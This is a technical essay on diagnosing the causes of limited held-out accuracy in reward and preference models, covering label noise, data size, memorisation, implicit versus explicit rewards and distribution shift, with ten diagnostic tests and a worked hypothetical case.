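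Underfitting doesn't explain the 10.6-point difference between explicit and implicit models either. Razin and colleagues checked that both kinds had roughly the same training loss, below 0.04, and a training accuracy above 99.3%. Training accuracy therefore exceeded held-out accuracy by more than 24 points for the explicit models and more than 34 for the implicit ones. If about 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong, both kinds must have memorised most of the wrong labels in their training set. Memorisation may have harmed the implicit models more. Comparing held-out scores from each epoch could test this.

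A loss this low also required large changes to the implicit models' token probabilities. An average loss below 0.04 means an average reward margin of at least 3.2, so with $\beta = 0.01$, tuning shifted the log-odds between the chosen and rejected responses by at least 320 nats on average. An explicit model can reach the same margin by scaling up its linear head.

Underfitting can't be ruled out in the 2024 experiments because Lin and colleagues give no training accuracies. At the learning rate and $\beta$ they later chose, the implicit Gemma 7B model scored 78.1% on held-out pairs after one epoch, 80.5% after two and 79.7% after three. One epoch was evidently too short, but nothing suggests that a longer run would have closed the remaining difference.

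The amount of training data is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Razin and colleagues used about a fiftieth as many training pairs as Lin and colleagues. Their explicit models scored roughly 5 points lower, and their implicit models roughly 14 points lower. A larger dataset contains more ways of wording good and bad answers, so fewer test responses would be unfamiliar to a model that relies on tokens. But the same pattern would appear if implicit rewards needed more examples for another reason, as Swamy and colleagues argue. The two studies also used different language models, several of which were smaller in the later study. Training both kinds of reward model from the same language model on increasing amounts of UltraFeedback would test the effect of data directly.

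The two studies' results also differ under domain shift. After training Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover maths and code, while the implicit model scored 71.7%. After training on HH-RLHF, the scores were 70.3% for the explicit model and 65.0% for the implicit one. Razin and colleagues found that implicit models scored higher on both maths and code pairs from the same benchmark. The advantage of implicit rewards under domain shift may therefore depend on a small training set or on the choice of language model.

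## Held-out pairs that differ from the training pairs

Implicit rewards are sensitive to new wording because they rely on particular tokens. Other differences between training and test pairs can lower the accuracy of any reward model, even if the test labels are no noisier than the training labels and the model has memorised nothing.

The simplest difference is in the proportion of easy and hard pairs. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when one answer contains an obvious error and 60% when the error is subtle. If 80% of the pairs in the training source have obvious errors and the rest have subtle ones, the model scores 84% on pairs from that source, whether or not it was trained on them. If 80% of the pairs in a test set have subtle errors instead, it scores 66%.

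### New prompts, other writers and different standards

A rule that works on the training prompts can fail on new ones. A model trained on questions about storing food may learn that the answer with the shorter time is safer. If the held-out prompts ask how long to cook chicken, a model using that rule will rank the dangerous answer higher.

A change in the source of the responses can have a similar effect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry reward that fits the data is $\ln\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$. Suppose a strong language model writes every chosen answer about rice and a weak one writes every rejected answer. The strong model uses bullet points 80% of the time, the weak one 20%, and the reward model can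 detect no other difference between their answers. The reward model then gives an answer with bullets a 94% chance of beating one without. That is correct for these training pairs, but if the strong model writes both test answers and its bullets have nothing to do with quality, the reward model will rank them correctly only half the time on average.

Annotators may also judge the held-out pairs by a different standard. If the training annotators like one-sentence answers and the test annotators like explanations, the two groups might disagree on 30% of pairs. A model that reproduced the first group's choices perfectly would then score 70% on the second group's labels, even though neither set contains mistakes.

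LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that accuracy fell when prompts or responses were unfamiliar, and that unfamiliar responses lowered it more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports how well reward models separate correct from incorrect answers written by different language models. One reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 0.66 on answers by Llama 3 8B and 0.56 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku, where 0.5 is chance. Claude 3 Haiku's mistakes may be harder to spot than Llama 3 8B's, so unfamiliar writing isn't necessarily the cause of the difference.

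Standards also differ between common datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly annotators favour particular traits, with zero meaning no effect. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in votes from a chatbot arena. Annotators favoured longer answers in all three, so a preference for length learned from MultiPref or PRISM would carry over to the arena votes, unlike one for politeness.

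A test set that looks very different from the training set isn't always hard. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models built on LLaMA under 69 shifts between training and test data. The models did remarkably well under the most extreme shifts, partly because they preferred text with high probability under a language model, which was often the right answer. They often failed on prompts that offered $100 for a wrong answer, which were designed to distinguish following instructions from producing plausible text.

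Using a reward model also creates a shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* points out that during reinforcement learning, the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Malik and colleagues found that the results of this training depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model lineage, which benchmark accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

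### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies two quantities that govern how well a reward learned from one set of comparisons ranks the pairs in another. The first is the true margin, the difference between the true rewards of two responses. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. For example, an error of 1.5 can reverse a true margin of 1 but not one of 2.

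The second quantity, connectivity, describes how well the training comparisons link the responses that appear in testing. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of reward functions that the model can express, and $\Delta_f$ the margin that a function $f$ gives a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

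This is the smallest possible ratio of two functions' disagreement on training pairs to their disagreement on test pairs. If it is low, some two functions give almost the same margins on training pairs but very different margins on test pairs. It equals 1 if the training and test comparisons have the same distribution.

Suppose a reward depends on two features of an answer about rice: whether it gives the right number of days, and whether it warns against leaving rice on the counter. In 99% of training pairs the answers differ only in the number of days, and in 1% only in the warning. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of pair. Two reward functions agree about the days, but one adds 0.5 for the warning and the other subtracts 0.5. Their mean squared disagreement is 0.01 in training and 0.5 in testing, so connectivity is 0.02. The training data contain little evidence about which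 function is right, but the two functions rank half of the test pairs in opposite ways.

The two quantities appear together in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability:

$$\text{Accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least $k$. The second is an upper bound on the share where the estimated margin is off by $k$ or more. $D$ is a constant. The complexity term Comp grows as the model class becomes more flexible and shrinks with more training data. Low connectivity can therefore cancel the benefit of a large dataset.

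In simulations with known rewards, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was low both when nearly all rejected responses were very bad and when nearly all were very good.

The bound assumes that the training labels follow the same true reward as the test labels, so it doesn't cover cases where the two sets are labeled by different standards. Connectivity doesn't depend on the labels, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every training pair would leave it unchanged, but the model would learn to prefer the worse answers.

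### Four training sets and one test set

The same researchers applied these ideas to the four reward heads described earlier. All four were linear functions of the same frozen Llama 3.1 8B representations and were tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs, so neither capacity nor noise in the test labels can explain the differences between them.

| Training set | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
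|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the highest connectivity and beat the two safety-focused datasets, despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback had larger margins than SHP and the best accuracy. The researchers conclude that good generalisation needs both high connectivity and large margins.

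Four datasets are limited evidence for that conclusion, and neither measure exactly matches the one in the theory. The margins in the table come from the trained heads, not from the true reward, so they partly reflect how much training scaled up the scores. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be close to 1, but the estimate is about 0.0009, so something other than the match between the two sets, perhaps sampling error, must have affected it. UltraFeedback may have done best because its training pairs came from the same source as the test pairs.

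The SHP result also gives reason to doubt that the 48% noise estimate for that dataset is a rate of independent label flips. At that rate, the head's 10,000 training labels would carry roughly as much information as 20 correct ones, and a head trained on so little would be unlikely to reach 78%.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between datasets on a larger scale. It studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

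Le and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. For each dataset, they trained a weak model with one to two billion parameters on half of the training pairs with their original labels. This model then estimated the probability of each preference in the other half, and they trained a model with eight billion parameters only on those estimates. For comparison, they trained a second eight-billion-parameter model on original labels. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

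One Llama model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Le and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on its source dataset and still transfer poorly to others.

In the full results, the strong models' advantage over their weak teachers carried over to other datasets. With ordinary training, the strong models beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the source dataset and 2.4 points on the others, and outperformed them in 22 of the 24 transfers. But the gain on the source dataset was a poor predictor of the gain in individual transfers. A Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched its teacher on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

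Absolute accuracy carried over less well. On a new dataset, the strong models scored 6.4 points below a baseline model of the same size trained on that dataset's original labels, compared with 1.0 point on their own dataset. Most of that loss is not due to weak labels, because models trained on another dataset's original labels also scored 5.2 points below that baseline. The table shows the Llama models trained on original labels.

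| Training set | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but 60.9% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.4 points. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of those points reflect a harder or noisier test set. The other 11.7 come from training on a different dataset. Comparing one model's scores on two test sets mixes these effects, so isolating the effect of the training data requires keeping the test set the same while changing the training set.

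A preference model is sometimes more accurate on pairs from a different dataset than on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. The Llama model trained on the original labels of Anthropic Harmless scored 72.5% on held-out pairs from that dataset and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%.

These experiments don't show which kind of shift lowers accuracy on held-out pairs. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, chosen responses average 389 and 56, and the two datasets used different annotation methods. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they changed prompts, responses and standards together.

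Fitting the source too closely was part of the problem. For the Llama model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3, using source validation pairs to decide when to stop training early raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 56.8%. A penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from their pretrained values raised it to 61.2%, about the same accuracy as training on the original labels gave. Across all transfers, though, the penalty reduced the average shortfall only from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

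### RMGAP: a hard benchmark or poor models?

The best of the 24 reward models tested on *RMGAP* has a pair accuracy of 69.97%, about 30 points below a perfect score. This gap shows that the models adapt poorly to users' preferences only if a better model could gain many of those points, which depends on how the researchers made the labels.

Language models wrote four answers to each existing prompt, in contrasting styles that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best choice. The label for each new prompt is the answer it was written for, so nobody chose between the answers.

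One set of answers defines armed robbery. For a prompt from someone preparing legal documents who needs a precise definition, the intended winner is a short, formal answer. Another answer is equally formal but longer and lists the elements of the offence. A lawyer could reasonably prefer the longer answer, but a reward model that ranked it higher would be marked wrong.

Language models also scored how clearly each prompt favoured the intended answer, and the four prompts had to average at least 7 out of 10. Three prompts with a score of 9 and one with a score of 1 would therefore pass, although 1 means little or no preference for the intended answer. The researchers inspected 20% of the items by hand but do not report how often people agreed with the labels. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore unknown, though it is unlikely to be much below the best model's 70%.

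Opposed preferences don't lower this ceiling. Each of the four answers wins for one prompt and loses for the other three, but the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so one scalar score can satisfy all four labels. A score that ranked the answers the same way for every prompt would get 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right. The best models clearly adjust to the prompt.

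If four users typed the same prompt and each wanted a different answer, 50% and 25% would be the limits for any model without information about the user.

The drop from pairs to best-of-four doesn't indicate a further weakness. The two records belong to different models, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the best pair accuracy, scored 49.16% on best-of-four, close to the record. If its errors on the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, it would have scored only about 34%.

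Some of the low scores come from the scoring method. When a language model gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10, a tie counted as an error. The instructions covered relevance, accuracy and helpfulness but not style, so four good answers could easily get the same mark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30% this way, well below the 50% expected from guessing without ties. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 58.1% when it gave marks and 69.8% when it ranked the four answers together.

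There is also evidence of a real weakness in the Skywork model. The benchmark phrases every prompt in three ways, and the model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three only 58% of the time. If the phrasings express the same preference, at least some of the changes in order are mistakes. They may not all affect accuracy, because the labels identify only the best answer and don't rank the other three. To work out how much of the missing 30 points is due to the models and how much to the benchmark, several people would have to choose among the same answers for each prompt.

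## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A held-out accuracy of 70% is compatible with every explanation so far: noisy labels, too little data, pairs the model never learned, dependence on particular tokens, and test pairs unlike the training pairs. Ten tests can narrow these down. Their order matters because the later tests use numbers from the earlier ones.

The table shows the result to expect from each test if one explanation were the only cause. A dash means the test doesn't help assess that explanation. Too little data and memorised pairs share a column because they usually occur together.

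| Test | Noisy labels | Too little data, memorised pairs | Underfitting | Token dependence | Shifted test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence interval | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Label ceiling | Close to held-out accuracy | Well above it | Well above it | Well above it | Well above it |
| 3. Training accuracy | At the ceiling | Above the ceiling | Below the ceiling | Can be high | Can be high |
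| 4. Fitting a few hundred pairs | Succeeds | Succeeds | May fail | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 5. Learning curves | Flat | Rise with data, may fall in late epochs | Rise with model size or longer training | Implicit reward catches up with more data | Rise on source pairs only |
| 6. Relabelled subset | Accuracy rises | Little change | Little change | Little change | Rises only if standards differed |
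| 7. Strength of preference | Errors mostly on close pairs | Errors on clear pairs too | Errors on clear pairs of certain kinds | Errors on clear pairs in new wording | Errors on clear pairs of unfamiliar kinds |
| 8. Paraphrased responses | No change | Drop on training pairs | No change | Implicit reward drops more than explicit | – |
| 9. Explicit head | Same accuracy | Similar accuracy | Both low if the base model is the limit | Explicit head does better | – |
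| 10. Calibration | Good, with cautious probabilities | Overconfident on new pairs | Can be good | Overconfident on new wording | Good on source pairs only |

Most models have several of these problems at once, so real results will be less tidy than the table.

### Sampling error (test 1)

The confidence interval shows whether there is anything to explain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population. For $n$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $H$, the standard error and the 95% interval are

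$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n}}, \qquad H \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

An accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.45 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either way. With 200 pairs it extends 6.4 points either way, and reducing that to one point takes about 8,000 pairs.

The interval is too narrow if the pairs aren't independent. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a test set may contain several pairs with the same prompt, and a model that handles the prompt badly may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between scores in the same group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one.

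Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because the models probably agree on most pairs. Suppose they score 70% and 68% on 1,000 pairs. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval of about 4.1 points either side of the difference. If only the better model is right on 6% of pairs and only the other is right on 4%, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, and the interval shrinks to just under 2 points either side. Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs, which a developer has to measure by repeating the training.

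### The ceiling and training accuracy (tests 2 and 3)

For the second test, several people relabel a random sample of the held-out pairs, and their disagreements give an estimate of the label ceiling. If the ceiling is 72% and the model scores 70%, better training can't raise its accuracy much. The new annotators need the same instructions the original annotators had, or the estimate will apply to a different task.

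*Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most preference datasets have too few raters per pair to give reliable probabilities. For one of its training sets, it instead collected ten labels per prompt from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is much cheaper than using human raters, but repeated labels from one language model measure that model's consistency. People may disagree far more, or about different pairs.

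The third test scores the finished model on its training pairs and compares the result with the ceiling for the training labels. The running accuracy in the training log cannot replace this score. For an implicit reward, the comparison must use reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy.

### Fitting a few hundred pairs (test 4)

A developer next picks about 300 training pairs at random and trains on them until the loss stops falling. A language model with billions of trainable parameters should rank nearly all of them as labelled, including those with wrong labels. If it can't, the likely causes are a learning rate that is too low, too few trainable parameters, or a programming error, such as cutting off long responses before the point where the two in a pair differ.

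Success rules out only these basic failures. Memorising 300 labels is much easier than learning a rule that holds for 100,000 pairs, so a model can pass and still underfit the full dataset.

As a control, a model trained on random labels should score about 50% on held-out pairs. A much higher score suggests that test labels have leaked into training. On public benchmarks, though, the score can differ from 50% by several points even when averaged over models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models trained entirely on random labels averaged 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench, two benchmarks for reward models.

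### Learning curves (test 5)

A developer can plot a learning curve by training separate models on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the pairs, then scoring them on the same held-out set. Other curves vary the model size or the number of epochs. Gains from more data suggest a shortage of data, and gains from a larger model suggest a limit on capacity. If held-out accuracy peaks and then falls with more epochs, memorisation is reducing it.

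In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, another 5 points would take about 23 times as much data. Detecting the gain from one doubling of the data is also hard, because if two models rank 10% of pairs differently, it takes more than 3,000 test pairs to distinguish a 1.1-point difference from sampling error.

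Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of data and model size, for models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, so a single run showed how accuracy changed as the model saw more data. The trends were less regular for some datasets, including the summaries.

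The gain per doubling varies with the dataset and the model. Shen and colleagues found the largest average gains on PKU-SafeRLHF, between 2.4% and 4.7%, and smaller gains for larger models. On HH-RLHF, models needed between 10% and 25% of the data to reach 95% of their final accuracy. That measure makes curves look flatter than they are, because random guessing is right 50% of the time, which is already 71% of a final accuracy of 70%.

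### What a flat learning curve shows

In the largest recent study, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs for one epoch, then measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

On pairs in which one response had a planted error or was well written but off topic, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, it fell consistently only for the 72-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tasks and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none. A developer who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that more data would not help with these tasks.

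On subjective preferences, loss soon stopped falling or even rose, for all model sizes. Other results in the same paper count against a label ceiling as the explanation, although the pattern looks like one. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some test annotators still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective sets. They leave open why more data still didn't help.

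They also fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three other preference datasets, some starting from the StackExchange model and some not. Style-adjusted accuracy on votes from a chatbot arena ranged from 64.8% to 68.9%. The labels in that test set therefore allowed higher accuracy than StackExchange training alone had reached, so that training lacked something that more pairs of the same kind didn't supply.

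A flat curve can have other causes too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters averaged 60.4% with a tenth of the training data, 64.8% with three tenths and 64.9% with half. A model that small may lack the capacity to learn more from extra data. *CDRRM* (2026) trained a judge that compares responses using a written list of criteria, and its performance levelled off after 3,000 examples. The researchers suggest that the criteria made the task easy enough to learn from few examples.

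Data quality may matter more than quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly every popular open preference dataset, separately and all together. None did better than a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

Some curves look flat only because progress is slow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the true reward of responses selected with a reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true preferences and supplied up to 300,000 labels. When the policy is free to move far enough from the reference model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 100,000 to 200,000 then increases the gain by only about 3%, even though the formula has no upper limit. The same form holds with and without label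 noise, so flattening alone isn't evidence of noise. This law describes reward, though, and accuracy may follow a different curve.

A flat curve therefore shows that, over the range tested, adding more pairs of the same kind does little to improve this model's results with this training method and test set. It doesn't establish the label ceiling. A rising curve is more informative because it shows that the smaller training runs were below the ceiling.

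### Relabelled pairs and the strength of preference (tests 6 and 7)

For the sixth test, careful annotators relabel a few hundred held-out pairs without seeing the old labels or the model's choices. If noisy labels caused most of the errors, the model's accuracy should rise on the new labels. If most of the errors are the model's own, its accuracy should hardly change.

The sample must include pairs where the model agreed with the original label. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong at random and the model's true accuracy is 76%, so it scores 68% on the original labels. Correcting labels only where the model disagreed with them would raise the score to about 80%, because wrong labels that matched the model's ranking would still count as correct.

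Small samples can also be unrepresentative. Bai and colleagues compared labels from researchers, crowd workers and their preference model on about 320 test pairs. The model's accuracy was several points lower on these pairs than on the whole test set. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree. In the summary study, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points.

Stiennon and colleagues reduced this problem by having people make small edits to improve a summary, which created pairs with a clearer answer. They then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. The model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. The reward model's bias towards longer summaries thus explained errors that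 people didn't make.

The seventh test groups held-out pairs by how strongly people preferred the chosen response, measured by votes or rating differences. Label noise from divided opinion should mostly affect close pairs. If the model makes many errors on pairs with unanimous votes, it has missed something people can see. The model's reward margins are a poor way to group the pairs because they measure its confidence instead of people's preferences.

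Poor accuracy on close pairs doesn't prove that noise is responsible. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, and they give three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and their scores are close together. Grouping pairs by other features can help separate such causes. Early in WorldPM's training, accuracy on validation pairs was 82% when the chosen response was longer and 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy rose slowly when the chosen response was shorter and stayed stable when it was longer, as expected if the model had first learned to favour length.

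### Paraphrases and an explicit head (tests 8 and 9)

To test whether an implicit reward depends on particular tokens, a developer can paraphrase the held-out responses and score both versions. If it does, its accuracy should fall more than an explicit reward model's on the same paraphrases. Paraphrasing training pairs usually causes a larger drop, but part of that drop may occur because the model memorised the original wording. The held-out responses are already new to the model, so a small drop on them doesn't rule out token dependence.

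People should check the paraphrases for changes in meaning, length and tone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrases of one question aren't independent, and recommends resampling whole questions to calculate error bars. Five paraphrases of each of 200 pairs give 1,000 results, but if results for the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,000 results carry only as much information as 333 independent pairs.

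The ninth test trains an explicit reward head on the same base model and the same pairs. Label noise and a shortage of data should affect both the explicit and the implicit reward, so a clear advantage for the explicit head suggests a problem with the implicit reward. The learning rate and number of epochs need to be tuned separately for each, or the difference may only reflect the settings. Even a fair comparison can't show whether the implicit reward does worse because it depends on specific tokens or because it needs more data. Combining this test with the paraphrase test gives better evidence than either alone.

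A developer comparing more than two models can use the method in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). It extends Miller's paired comparison with a statistical model that gives each group of related questions its own random effect. The statistical model assumes equal variation in every group, so the paper recommends checking it against Miller's clustered standard errors.

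### Calibration (test 10)

A preference model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, that response should win about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by probability and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\,\big|$$

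Shen and colleagues point out that if the chosen response always comes first in a preference pair, the first response wins every time, and a model that correctly predicts a 70% chance of winning will look badly calibrated. They avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order.

Memorisation tends to make a model overconfident on new pairs. Bai and colleagues trained mostly for a single epoch. Their helpfulness models were very well calibrated, and their models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Liu and colleagues corrected possible overconfidence in open preference models by replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, estimated on half of the data. This correction makes the probabilities more reliable but doesn't teach the model anything new about which response is better.

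Calibration error is hard to interpret without accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.6% for the base model to 90.9% for the best trained version, and calibration error fell from 26.7% to 5.2%. But wrong training labels can also improve calibration, as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

A well-calibrated model may still be less accurate than the label ceiling allows. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability. The coin may be fair, or there may be two kinds of biased coin that the model can't tell apart. The predictions are calibrated in both cases, but a better model could improve on them only in the second. A calibrated preference model's average confidence equals its own accuracy, which a better model might exceed,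 so it gives only a lower bound on the ceiling.

### An invented case from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 80,000 preference pairs and tunes a language model with DPO on 5,000 of them as a pilot. The implicit reward ranks 95% of the training pairs and 68% of 2,000 held-out pairs correctly. The two sets share no prompts, and they come from the same source, so a distribution shift between them is unlikely.

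The held-out accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Five careful annotators then relabel 500 held-out pairs, and their majority disagrees with the original label on 15%. If the majority is right and the errors are independent, the ceiling is 85%, give or take 3 points. On those assumptions, label noise accounts for about 15 of the 32 missing points.

Training accuracy is 10 points above the ceiling and held-out accuracy is 17 points below it, which together make up the 27-point generalisation gap. If wrong labels are as common in the training set as in the test set, the model must have memorised at least two thirds of the wrong training labels. But held-out accuracy was 67% after one epoch and 68% after both two and three, so longer training did no visible harm. The model also fits 300 pairs perfectly, so a basic fault in the training is unlikely.

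On the annotators' new labels, the model scores 76%, as the formula for random flips predicts. It gets 16% of the pairs that annotators agreed on unanimously wrong, so disagreement among annotators can't explain all of its errors. Its average confidence on held-out pairs is 91%, far above its accuracy, which is consistent with memorisation.

An explicit head trained on the same 5,000 pairs scores 74%, which differs from the implicit model's score by 6 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way. Paraphrasing lowers the implicit model's accuracy by 8 points and the explicit model's by 2, which suggests that much of the difference comes from dependence on tokens.

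Finally, the developer trains both kinds of model on all 80,000 pairs. The explicit model reaches 82% and the implicit one 80%. A larger explicit model scores 82.4%, too small a gain to matter on 2,000 pairs.

Switching to an explicit head gains 6 points with 5,000 pairs but only 2 with 80,000, so the number of points attributed to token dependence depends on whether the head or the number of pairs is changed first.

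| Source of missing points | Explicit head first, then more data | More data first, then explicit head |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 15 | 15 |
| Token dependence | 6 | 2 |
| Too little data | 8 | 12 |
| Not assigned | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 32 |

Either more data or an explicit head would recover 4 of the points, so they count toward both causes. The last 3 points could come from the model's limits or from too little data even then, but they are also within the ceiling's margin of error. The row for token dependence is an upper estimate because the explicit head may have other advantages.

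### What one label per pair leaves open

One label per pair is generally not enough to distinguish label noise from regularities that the model has failed to learn. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred response a 70% chance on every pair, and so matches 70% of the labels. It could be that 70% of people agree with the model on each pair, in which case no model could score higher. Or it could be that everyone agrees with it on 70% of the pairs and disagrees with it on the rest, in which case a better model could score 100%.

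A second label from another person distinguishes the two cases. Two people would agree on 58% of pairs in the first case and on 100% in the second. Johnson and colleagues use this idea in training by having a model predict two labels for the same input and showing it one before it predicts the other. If seeing the first label changes the prediction for the second, the model hadn't learned the true probabilities. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the same idea to predictions of numbers and also concludes that single labels reveal only the total uncertainty unless one makes assumptions about how the data arose.

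Separating careless mistakes from stable differences in taste still takes repeated labels from the same person.

Even with only one label per pair, learning curves can reveal a shortage of data or capacity, and comparison with an explicit reward head can show that the implicit reward is lagging.

In the invented case, one label per held-out pair would have shown only that the ceiling was at least about 82%, the best model's score. The remaining 18 points could have come from noise or from anything the models had failed to learn. A second label of the same quality on each pair would have agreed with the first about 74.5% of the time. By the bounds given earlier, that agreement rate would put the ceiling between 82% and 85%, apart from sampling error.

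## What the diagnosis implies for reward model design

A model can lose held-out accuracy for several reasons, and a remedy recovers only the points lost to the cause it addresses. If label noise caps accuracy at 75% and a model scores 74%, a model ten times larger can gain at most one point on those labels. Regularisation would do little for the underfitted model described earlier, because it keeps a model from fitting its training pairs too closely, and this model doesn't fit them closely enough. Even if regularisation closed the whole generalisation gap, held-out accuracy would rise by one point and stay 13 points below the ceiling.

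| Main cause | Remedies that address it | Remedies that mostly waste effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the test set | Several labels per test pair | A larger model, more training pairs |
| Wrong labels in the training set | Relabelling, soft targets, filtering | A larger model alone |
| Memorised pairs | Fewer epochs, soft targets, ensembles | Longer training |
| Underfitting | A larger model, longer training, written reasoning | Stronger regularisation |
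| Token dependence | An explicit head, more varied wording | Cleaner labels |
| Shifted test pairs | Training pairs like the new ones | More pairs from the old source |

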